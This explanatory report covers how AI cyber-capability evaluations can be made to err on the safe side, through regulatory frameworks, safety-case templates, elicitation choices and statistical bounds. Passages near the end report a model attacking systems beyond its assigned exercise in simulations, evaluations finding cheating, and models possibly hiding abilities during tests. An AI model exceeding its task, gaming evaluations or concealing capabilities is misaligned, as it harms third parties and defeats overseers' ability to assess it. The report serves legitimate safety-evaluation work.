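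California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, for example if a developer breaks its own framework or makes false statements about catastrophic risk. No official has to approve the framework first. A developer that sets a lax limit and keeps to it can therefore comply with the law, although anyone can read the framework and criticise the limit.

### The US voluntary testing framework

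The federal government has its own limit, but it is secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed the framework on time and that developers could decline to take part.

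A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer is asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The threshold therefore determines who gets early access to a model, not whether the model is safe to release.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that the executive order does not publicly define a covered model or give criteria for choosing trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation wants government-funded research centres with security clearance to check the standard, while federal agencies keep the final decision.

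It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them. But the government could publish the kind of limit it uses, the margin and the required confidence without revealing the questions. Currently, an outside reviewer cannot tell whether a shortcut in the test could change the result.

Another part of the government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests advanced models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no federal agency or AI company has to act on its findings, and that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June. Before the new framework was ready, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI tested at least one of the Anthropic models days before the model went offline, but its results seem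 to have had little influence on the outcome.

| | FDA draft | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | US testing framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Whether to rely on an AI model for a stated question about a drug | Whether the developer goes ahead with development, release or use | The developer's own decision on release or use | Whether to ask for early government access |
| **Limit** | Proposed by the company for each use | Tiers set by the developer | Thresholds set and published by the developer | Classified |
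| **Capability or risk** | Performance, with stricter criteria for higher risk | Mainly capability | Capability, linked to a legal definition of catastrophe | Cyber capability |
| **Margin** | No general rule | Required, but of no fixed size | Not required | Not public |
| **Who can reject the method** | The FDA | The Commission, through its powers under the AI Act | Nobody in advance, though the state can act on false statements and broken commitments | The NSA director decides which models are covered, but developers can decline to take part |

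### Why capability limits are easier to test

Other industries often use risk limits. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures preventing a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A comparable AI rule might limit how much a model increases the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

An evaluator can test a capability limit by giving a model tasks and counting its successes. To test a risk limit, the evaluator also has to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model, how often safeguards will stop them and how much harm the rest will do. The evaluator has little history to base these estimates on, and a developer has an incentive to choose ones that make the risk look low.

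The invented hospital attack from earlier illustrates the difference. Suppose unskilled criminal groups attack hospitals 200 times a year and succeed 1 time in 100, so two attacks succeed. A regulator decides that an AI model may add at most two more successful attacks a year. If the number of attempts stays the same, the model may raise the success rate to at most 2 in 100.

Now suppose experts judge that criminals using the model would succeed against real hospitals one-tenth as often as the model succeeds against replica networks. The capability limit is then a success rate of 20 percent on the replicas. The evaluator can test the model against this limit directly and no longer has to estimate the number of criminals.

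But the limit can be too lenient or too strict if the estimates behind it are wrong. If the model attracts new criminals and attempts double to 400 a year, a 2 percent success rate produces eight successful attacks. That is six more than before, three times the permitted increase, although the model still scores 20 percent and passes. If safeguards block most criminals, a model that scores 30 percent fails even though it may add fewer than two attacks a year.

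The regulator could use pessimistic estimates when it sets the limit. If it assumes 400 attempts a year and real hospitals no harder to attack than the replicas, it must lower the capability limit from a 20 percent success rate to 1 percent to stay within the permitted total of four successful attacks. Perhaps no useful model could meet that limit. The Breakthrough Institute made much the same complaint about assuming a reactor accident every year.

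Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk limits, use them to help set capability limits, and then rely mainly on the capability limits. Using risk limits this way at least gives a reason for the number in the capability limit and makes it harder for a company to change what counts as acceptable after seeing the results. They would give risk limits more weight if risk estimates improved.

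Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which means weighing harm against benefits, the cost of safeguards and the uncertainty in all of them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to do this. In the hospital example, an evaluator can work out the 20 percent figure, but accepting two extra attacks a year is a political choice.

### Making developers state their assumptions

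Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Independent experts would review the justifications, and the developer would publish them unless doing so would be dangerous. For a model that already exists, there are at least three such assumptions:

- **Threats.** The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
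- **Test tasks.** A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous task.
- **Elicitation.** The evaluators have drawn out the model's full relevant ability.

The assumption about test tasks is easy to get wrong. A model that never gets past a hospital's firewall may still be able to lock the hospital's records, because it might write an email that persuades a nurse to reveal a password. Failing to get past the firewall is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot carry out the attack.

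Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Evaluators can ask experts what criminals know and give themselves more access to the model than criminals will have. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for an AI system that acts on its own, since it may find a route that no human has thought of or deliberately do badly on the test.

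Forecasts about future models need more assumptions. Developers often plan to watch for warning signs, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the weaker abilities appear early enough for evaluators to notice them before the dangerous ones emerge. Suppose a developer tests its model each time the training compute doubles. If the dangerous ability needs only 50 percent more compute than the warning sign, both can appear between two tests. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can yet predict the size of this gap, or even whether it exists.

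Development would stop if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or the developer could not justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. Without such a justification, evaluations could still provide useful information, but developers could not use them to argue that a system is safe.

NRC staff apply a similar rule when they reject a bounding analysis with a weak justification. The reactor owner can usually keep running the plant without the proposed change, whereas an AI developer would have to stop work. Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, so their rule could halt much of the development of advanced AI if regulators applied it now. People who expect great benefits from AI, or who think the danger is remote, will consider that too strict. The requirement to state and justify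 assumptions is useful even to them, because a regulator could adopt it with a milder penalty, such as allowing only a limited release.

### Leaving the choice of method open

Barnett and Thiergart's proposal does not tell developers which test to use. Regulators have good reasons not to prescribe one in early rules. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors warn that waiting leaves society exposed, but also that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies. The NRC, for example, took 14 years to add a realistic alternative to its prescribed calculation for emergency core cooling.

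The FDA may also need new methods for generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the agency recognises that exhaustive testing may be impractical for these devices. It is considering assessments modelled on how doctors qualify, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by a trial in realistic clinical conditions. It might also accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

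Koessler and colleagues add that risk limits can help avoid locking in premature safety measures. If a rule limits the amount of harm, a developer can replace an old safeguard with a better one, whereas a rule that requires a specific safeguard may force the developer to keep it after attackers have learned to defeat it.

When a regulator leaves the method open, nobody knows in advance what will pass, a problem that applicants under the NRC's Part 53 may face. A regulator can reduce this uncertainty by fixing the form of the claim a developer must prove, while still letting the developer choose the test.

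### A template for a testable claim

The claim "Our model does not pose a significant cyber risk" is hard to test because no particular result would prove it false. A testable claim needs seven elements. The template below is a proposal, not part of any existing rule, and the hospital example is again invented.

| Element | What the developer states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model version, its tools and its safeguards | Version 3, with internet access and all safeguards removed |
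| User | Who is using it, with what skills and money | A criminal group with no skilled programmers and $10,000 |
| Harm | The event to avoid | The group locks a hospital's patient records |
| Conditions | Where and how the test takes place | Replica hospital networks with ordinary defences, and three days for each attack |
| Limit | The result that the system must stay below | Success on 20 percent of the networks |
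| Confidence | How sure the developer must be that the true value is below the limit | 95 percent |
| Period | How long the claim holds | Six months after release, or until the system changes |

The full claim is that for six months after release, a criminal group with $10,000 and no skilled programmers could use version 3, even without its safeguards, to lock the patient records on fewer than 20 percent of such networks in three days. The developer must show this with 95 percent confidence.

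Each element affects the test. Because the claim is about people using a model, testing the model alone may not be enough. The FDA likewise wants companies that make AI that works with a human to evaluate the two together. If the developer wants credit for its safeguards, it has to put them back into the description of the system and test whether criminals can get around them.

The confidence level must be chosen explicitly, because even the NRC is stricter about it for some decisions than for others. In its draft, the FDA asks for confidence intervals for every performance estimate but does not name a level. If a developer measures a success rate of 18 percent on a small number of networks, the measured rate is below the 20 percent limit, but the developer probably cannot show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below it too.

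The claim applies for a set period, so it has to account for improvements made after the test. If the developer expects better prompting to double the success rate within six months, the rate at release has to be below 10 percent to stay below 20 percent. If the developer gives the model a new tool after two months, the claim no longer describes the system, and the developer has to repeat the test or explain why the tool makes no difference.

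## Whether an AI capability test can be shown to err on the safe side

To err on the safe side, a capability test has to overstate what the model could do in a real attack. Suppose a developer claims that its model would break into fewer than 20 percent of ordinary hospital networks. The model's failure on a test supports that claim only if the test gave it a good chance of succeeding. If the model fails with every advantage the evaluators could think of, it would probably also fail for a criminal who has fewer.

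AI evaluators often use "conservative" in the opposite sense from nuclear regulators. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, as calling its results for two models a "conservative estimate" and "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI has also described estimates from tests run with little computing power as "too conservative". In both cases it meant that the models can probably do more than it measured. That warning is useful, but an estimate that is too low is unsafe when a developer uses it to argue that a model is harmless, and a nuclear regulator would call it optimistic.

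### Which way each choice moves the score

Several choices normally raise a model's score. Each removes a possible excuse for a failure, but each can also mislead.

| Choice | Excuse it removes if the model fails | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | The model could do the task but declined | The extra training damages other skills |
| Adding tools | The model lacked equipment that an attacker would have | The model handles the tool badly and loses time |
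| Allowing more attempts and computing | The model ran out of time or luck | The score is a majority vote, and the model's usual answer is wrong |
| Giving hints | The model lacked a fact that an attacker might know | The hint leads the model away from a better route |
| Setting an easier task | The test was harder than the real attack | The task needs a skill that the real attack does not |

Removing refusals can greatly raise a model's test score. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss, a model OpenAI was preparing to release for anyone to download and modify. On one set of biology questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. After extra training that removed the refusals and improved its knowledge, it beat the human experts' score. The researchers also checked that removing the refusals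 had not lowered its scores on general tests.

The effect of tools is less predictable. A web browser helped gpt-oss with biology but hardly at all with hacking, where 74 percent of the time the model did not try to browse. It also wasted time on slow commands and misjudged the time limits of its tools. Evaluators can guard against underestimating a model's capability by running the test with and without each tool and keeping the higher score.

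Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (short chunks of text) that a model may process, and this limit has a large effect on results in long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8 percent of its short hacking exercises only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. No model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tend to be most like a real attack.

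If evaluators count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, extra attempts cannot lower the score. They may overstate the threat, but for an inability argument that error is on the safe side. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. A criminal might make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but that many on a live network would probably alert the defenders.

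Giving a model hints also makes a test more conservative, because a criminal may already know what the hints reveal. In the same study, every model scored zero on the five practice networks unless it had hints.

An easier task can give an upper limit on a harder one. Suppose an attack needs n steps, and pᵢ is the chance that the model completes step i after completing all the earlier ones. The chance of the whole attack is

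p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

which cannot be larger than the smallest of the p's. In the hospital example, evaluators could place the model behind the firewall with a working password and count how often it manages to lock the records. If it succeeds 3 percent of the time from there, it cannot succeed more than 3 percent of the time from outside by that route, leaving aside the statistical uncertainty in the 3 percent. The starting position must be at least as good as any the model could reach by itself.

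The upper bounds for different routes add up. If the model could also trick staff by email, and that route succeeds at most 12 percent of the time, the total is at most 15 percent, still below the 20 percent limit. A third route that nobody listed, with a 10 percent chance of success, could raise the total to 25 percent, above the limit.

A model can also fail a task before it reaches the part that tests the relevant skill. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network. If it had started beside the industrial controls and still failed, the result would have been much more informative.

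Some choices in test design could make a test either overstate or understate a model's capability, and evaluators don't know which. A replica network may be easier or harder to attack than a real one, and volunteers may be more or less skilled than criminals. Cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found in all its cyber capability evaluations, raises a similar problem. Counting a run in which the model cheated as a success may overstate its skill, but counting it as a failure may ignore a trick that a criminal would use.

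### The inability argument in 2024

Two proposals from 2024 show how developers hoped to turn test results into an inability argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the argument for cyberattacks roughly as follows:

1. The developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The limit is in words, because the researchers thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably.
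2. The developer separates conventional attacks from novel ones. It tests for conventional attacks. For novel ones it relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline.
3. For conventional attacks, it lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests at least the easiest. One example is a technical person with no security training who looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. If the model cannot help even there, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.
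4. It chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the real attack. In "capture the flag" exercises, for instance, the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. The pass mark depends on how well people of different skill levels do without the model.
5. It tests the model in several ways, for example working alone and helping a person.
6. It shows that the results stayed below the pass mark and that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

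Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", or reasons a step might fail. Commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. A hostile state might train the model further on a private collection of software flaws. For gaps in elicitation like this one, they fall back on setting the pass mark low enough that the model would still not be dangerous after some unexpected improvement.

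A few months earlier, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) had similarly proposed, in *Safety Cases*, testing models on easier versions of a dangerous task and measuring how far the hardest version a model can do is from the real task. In their view, a large margin makes the argument conservative, because better prompts or software could improve the model considerably without making it dangerous. Their example was GPT-2, an early language model that was unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever anyone did with it.

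The size of the margin can be checked in the same way as the risk that a reactor analysis leaves out. Let m be the length of the longest task the model can do, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and T the length at which it becomes dangerous. If later elicitation could multiply m by a factor g, the developer has to show that

m × g < T.

Neither 2024 paper gives a figure for g. AISI has since measured the effect of more computing alone. When it raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of hacking task that one recent model could do rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, a factor of six. For the strongest models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven.

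Given these figures, a twofold margin looks small. Under the eight-hour limit in METR's sample policy, a developer that had tested only with the smaller budget would need a result below about 69 minutes to allow for a sevenfold gain. This comparison is rough because AISI counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds 80 percent of the time, whereas METR's policy uses 50 percent. If a developer tests with the larger budget, its result already includes that gain, and it needs a margin only for further gains.

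A developer that bases its margin on past progress may also make it too small if it measured that progress with small test budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI found that such tests understated both the models' ability and how fast it was improving. The trend was about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget.

Inability arguments for hacking have since become much harder to make. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on such arguments for the systems of the time. Before releasing its Astra model in 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Clymer and colleagues had already rated the usefulness of inability arguments for very powerful systems as "weak", because a system that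 could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back. Anyone can then retrain the model, so testing only the released version is not enough. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore retrained it to try to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and did not release the retrained versions.

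Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, suitable data and several million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. For biology, they trained the model on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges and kept a harder, professional-level set for the final test.

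They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level:

| Area | Result after retraining |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the others |
| Biology, tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal to o3 on average |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly better than before, but within the margin of error, and below o3 |
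| Five practice networks | Zero for every model without hints |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either area.

Several features of the study make its result more conservative. The attacker had far more skill and money than most criminals, and the researchers removed the model's refusals. None of the other methods they tried, including training on successful examples from another model, raised the hacking score by more than four percentage points. The researchers expected a professional to solve all five practice networks. Four of them were easy, and failing an easy network is stronger evidence of inability than failing a hard one.

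Other features of the test may have made the model look weaker than it could become. The researchers acknowledged that their training data was fairly small and their software was simple. Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and giving up too early, which better software might correct. Clymer and colleagues also consider a failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence than a failure after training on human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model never finds a working method.

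The comparison with o3 also assumes that OpenAI was right to judge o3 below High, and the SecureBio results showed almost no gap between o3 and gpt-oss. The study was a serious attempt to test the worst case and a reasonable basis for a release decision in 2025, but it did not establish the most that anyone could ever get from the model.

### A hardened network that two models broke into

AISI's December 2026 test produced the opposite kind of result. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on the simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Security specialists helped build the network, and AISI did not deliberately add a way in. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no password for it. Its task was to gain administrator control of the research systems.

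| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Mathur also reports that an unrelated fault cut short one further GPT-6 Astra run. The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

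Some of the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards meant to stop them from hacking. The network had automatic protection software, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. A router setup error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI plans to test future models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

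A real attacker would face more obstacles, so these advantages would make a failure more convincing but make a success less convincing as a forecast of real harm. The Astra models might have failed against an alert security team or from the intended starting point. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

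Other conditions made the task harder than many real attacks. The NCSC thought the network might be more secure than many that companies use. The models had no internet access and no human helper, and Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. The result shows that these models can break into a hardened network that has no active defenders, but not how often criminals would succeed. A developer arguing that such a model is safe must now rely on safeguards, monitoring or defenders.

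AISI had also disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, and if the model had the same extra access, it failed under generous conditions. Its failures are good evidence that it could not break into this network alone with the computing power it had, but they don't show whether it could break into a weaker one.

A developer looking only at those failures could not have known how close the next model was to success, because a model that completes eight of ten stages scores zero on the full attack, the same as one that completes none. The score went from zero to 100 percent between one model and its successor, a jump that resembles the cliff edges in reactor analysis. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. The sudden jump is a good reason to follow Clymer and colleagues'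 advice to include easier versions of a task.

### Why an upper limit is hard to establish

Unlike the fire analyst's probability of damage, the capability that elicitation can draw out of a model has no known maximum. Evaluators can report their best result, but someone else may find a better prompt the next day. The most promising answer is to keep raising the token budget until the score stops rising. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" based on this idea, and in a set of healthcare tasks it found that every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. On hacking tasks, scores often keep rising. Even when a model stops improving with more tokens, it may still improve with better tools or training.

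Evaluators can also miss a way of causing harm. To address this, Goemans and colleagues propose testing the easiest attacks, since a model that cannot help with those should not be able to help with harder ones. This works if tasks that are easier for people are also easier for the model, which is not always true. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, even though they were better overall. A model could therefore fail at an attack that experts consider easy and succeed at one they consider harder.

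Monitoring after release can catch some of what the evaluators missed. But Goemans and colleagues admit that a new kind of attack may cause harm before anyone responds, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a successful product. Monitoring helps even less with an open model, because the developer can't watch every copy or recall them.

Later improvements can make a sound result out of date. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, an industrial attack that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. For a model on the company's own computers, a good solution is to limit the claim to a fixed period, as in the hospital example. A claim about an open model has no natural end, so the developer has to allow for many years of improvements.

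The other models available can also change after a test. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rival open models is therefore out of date, though criminals who can download stronger models have less use for gpt-oss.

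A test of misuse does not show what a model will do unasked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) describes a test in which the model was asked only to complete a hacking exercise. In some simulations it also attacked systems outside the exercise, for example by tampering with software that others rely on. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Another AI system simulated the whole environment, so no real systems were harmed.

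In principle, a sound finding that a model cannot carry out an attack on request also rules out the model carrying it out on its own initiative. Once a model can carry out the attack, evaluators need separate tests of its conduct, because a misuse test that orders the model to attack does not measure how often it would attack without an order.

Models may also behave differently during tests. The best check proposed in 2024 was to train the model directly on the dangerous task, which would make it harder for the model to hide an ability.

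### A cautious-looking baseline that hides uplift

In an uplift study, let a be people's success rate with the model and b their rate without it. The uplift is

a − b.

Suppose unaided people complete a harmful task 10 percent of the time and people with the model complete it 35 percent of the time, an uplift of 25 percentage points. An evaluator without good data on unaided people might try to be cautious by assuming that they succeed 30 percent of the time. The calculated uplift would then be only 5 points. If the limit is 10 points, the model would pass easily even though its true uplift is 15 points over the limit.

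| Assumed success rate without the model | Success rate with the model | Calculated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 35 points |
| 10% (true value) | 35% | 25 points |
| 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| 30% | 35% | 5 points |

The 30 percent assumption exaggerates how dangerous criminals already are. This makes an estimate of the change optimistic, as does assuming that a reactor's backup system always fails, though it would be conservative in an estimate of the total danger before the model's release. A conservative estimate of uplift needs a high value for people with the model and a low one for people without it. If the evaluator has no data on unaided people, the safest assumption is that they never succeed, which makes the uplift equal to the full 35 percent.

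An evaluator can accidentally overestimate the unaided rate. Volunteers in a study may be university students who know more than most criminals. They may also use another AI model if the evaluators forbid only the one under test. The effect of low motivation is harder to judge, because the calculated uplift is too high if low motivation affects only the group without the model, and too low if it affects the group with the model more. Goemans and colleagues recommend experiments to measure what people can do unaided, but warn that volunteers may not have a real attacker's motives or practical constraints.

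In their template, overestimating the trained group's skill is just as unsafe as overestimating the unaided group's. The template is meant to test whether the model can raise a person without security training to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". If apprentices really solve 30 percent of the tasks, untrained people who solve 35 percent with the model have reached that level. But the result will look harmless if the evaluator assumes that apprentices solve 50 percent.

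Wallace and colleagues erred on the safe side when they compared gpt-oss with other open models. They retrained gpt-oss for harm but not the other models, so they underestimated what criminals could already do with those models. The comparison therefore overstated how much gpt-oss added to the existing danger, and they still found that it added little.

They also warned against looking only at the risk each release adds. Suppose five open models appear one after another, and each raises the success rate by 5 points. Every developer can correctly report an uplift of 5 points, while the success rate climbs from 10 percent to 35. A regulator can prevent this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, the 10 percent that people achieved before the first model appeared.

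## What a run of failed attempts proves about an AI model

Suppose the evaluators in the hospital example have given the model every advantage they could think of, and it still fails every time. How much the developer can claim depends on the number of attempts. Ten failures in a row are still compatible with a model that succeeds in one attempt out of four.

### From failures to an upper bound

Let p be the true chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the evaluator rejects every value of p that would make such a run less than 5 percent likely. The highest value left is the upper bound:

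(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. This approximation is always slightly higher than the exact bound, so it is conservative.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Shortcut 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
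| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 14 | 19% | 21% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The developer needs only 14 failed attempts for the 20 percent limit in the hospital example, but 299 for a limit of 1 percent and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1 percent.

Long tests are expensive, so evaluators often run only a few. AISI ran three older models five times each on The Last Ones, at its largest budget of 100 million tokens. None of them completed the attack, but a model with a 45 percent success rate could still fail five times in a row. AISI also counts how many of the attack's 32 steps a model completes, which is more informative than the number of complete successes when there are so few runs. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, averaged 22 steps, and the next best averaged 16.

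The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. If the model's true rate were at or above the limit, the method would wrongly clear the model at most 5 percent of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that this particular model is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

A regulator can ask for more than 95 percent confidence. Showing with 99 percent confidence that the harm rate is below 1 percent takes 459 failed attempts in a row. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator starts out thinking that danger and safety are equally likely. The test then has to shift the odds towards safety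 by a factor of 100. This takes 915 failed attempts in a row when distinguishing a harm rate of 1 percent from half that rate, and 9,204 when distinguishing 0.1 percent from half that rate.

If the model sometimes succeeds, the evaluator calculates the probability that a model exactly at the limit would have that many successes or fewer. The model passes if that probability is 5 percent or less. The hospital test needs 14 attempts if the model never succeeds, 22 if it succeeds once, and 30 if it succeeds twice. If the measured rate is 18 percent, which is close to the 20 percent limit, the developer would need to test about 1,100 networks to show that the true rate is below the limit.

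### The chance that a safe model passes

The power of such a test is the chance that a model whose true success rate is below the limit will pass. Suppose the limit is 1 percent, and evaluators make 299 attempts and allow no successes. A model with a true rate of 0.01 percent passes 97 percent of the time. At 0.1 percent it passes 74 percent of the time, and at 0.5 percent, half the limit, only 22 percent. To give a model with a 0.5 percent rate a roughly 80 percent chance of passing, the evaluators need about 2,000 attempts and can allow up to 12 successes.

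Comparing two models takes even more data. If one model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts, Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting that another model gives them half as often. With AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, they would have only a 23 percent chance. Yet if none of a model's 520 answers is harmful, that is more than enough to show that its rate on such prompts is below 1 percent. A developer who wants to show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code therefore has a harder statistical task than one who wants to show that a single model's rate is below a fixed limit.

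Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) applied one-sided tests like these to published data in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* They found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too few attempts to support the limits implied by the accompanying policy claims.

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Without the number of trials, nobody outside the company can calculate the bound.

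### Testing many capabilities

Suppose a developer tests 20 capabilities, each at 95 percent confidence. If the model were exactly at the limit on all of them, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 percent by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25 percent for each. With a limit of 1 percent, each capability needs 597 failed attempts instead of 299, or 11,940 in total. Testing 100 capabilities raises the number for each only to 757.

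The developer can leave out the correction if it will release the model only after the model passes the tests for all 20 capabilities. A model over the limit on even one capability would then be released only if it passed the test for that capability, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. The correction matters when people act on each result separately, for example by removing a safeguard for every capability whose test the model passes.

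Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version based on the Simes method, which is less strict but needs assumptions about how the tests are related. The developer can instead fix the order of the tests in advance, run each at the full 5 percent and stop at the first one the model fails. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses this method to decide how early a reasoning model may stop thinking. The method works because wrongly clearing any capability requires wrongly clearing the first one in the list that is over the limit. But one failure leaves every later capability untested, so the developer should put the ones most likely to pass first.

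### Stopping early

An evaluator cannot keep extending a test until the model passes. Suppose the limit on the model's success rate is 1 percent, and the evaluator plans 299 attempts but sees one success. A test planned for 473 attempts may allow one success, so the evaluator continues to 473 and clears the model if it doesn't succeed again. For a model exactly at the limit, this second chance raises the probability of wrongly passing from 5 to 7.6 percent.

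In a sequential test, the evaluator can check the results after every attempt without losing the guarantee. One common version, the sequential probability ratio test, compares how well two success rates fit the results so far, such as the limit of 1 percent and a safer rate of 0.1 percent. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009, and each success multiplies it by 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.1. The model passes when the ratio reaches 20, which is 1 ÷ 0.05.

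If the true rate is 1 percent or higher, the ratio has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test lasts. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with fewer samples, relies on a general form of this guarantee.

A model that never succeeds passes after 332 attempts, slightly more than the 299 of a fixed test, because the evaluator is allowed to keep testing. One success adds about 254 to the number of failures the model needs to pass. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent eventually passes, after about 445 attempts on average. A fixed test that clears the same model 97 percent of the time needs 628 attempts and allows two successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40 percent when the capability is absent. In practice, evaluators also set a stopping point so that they don't test a dangerous model forever.

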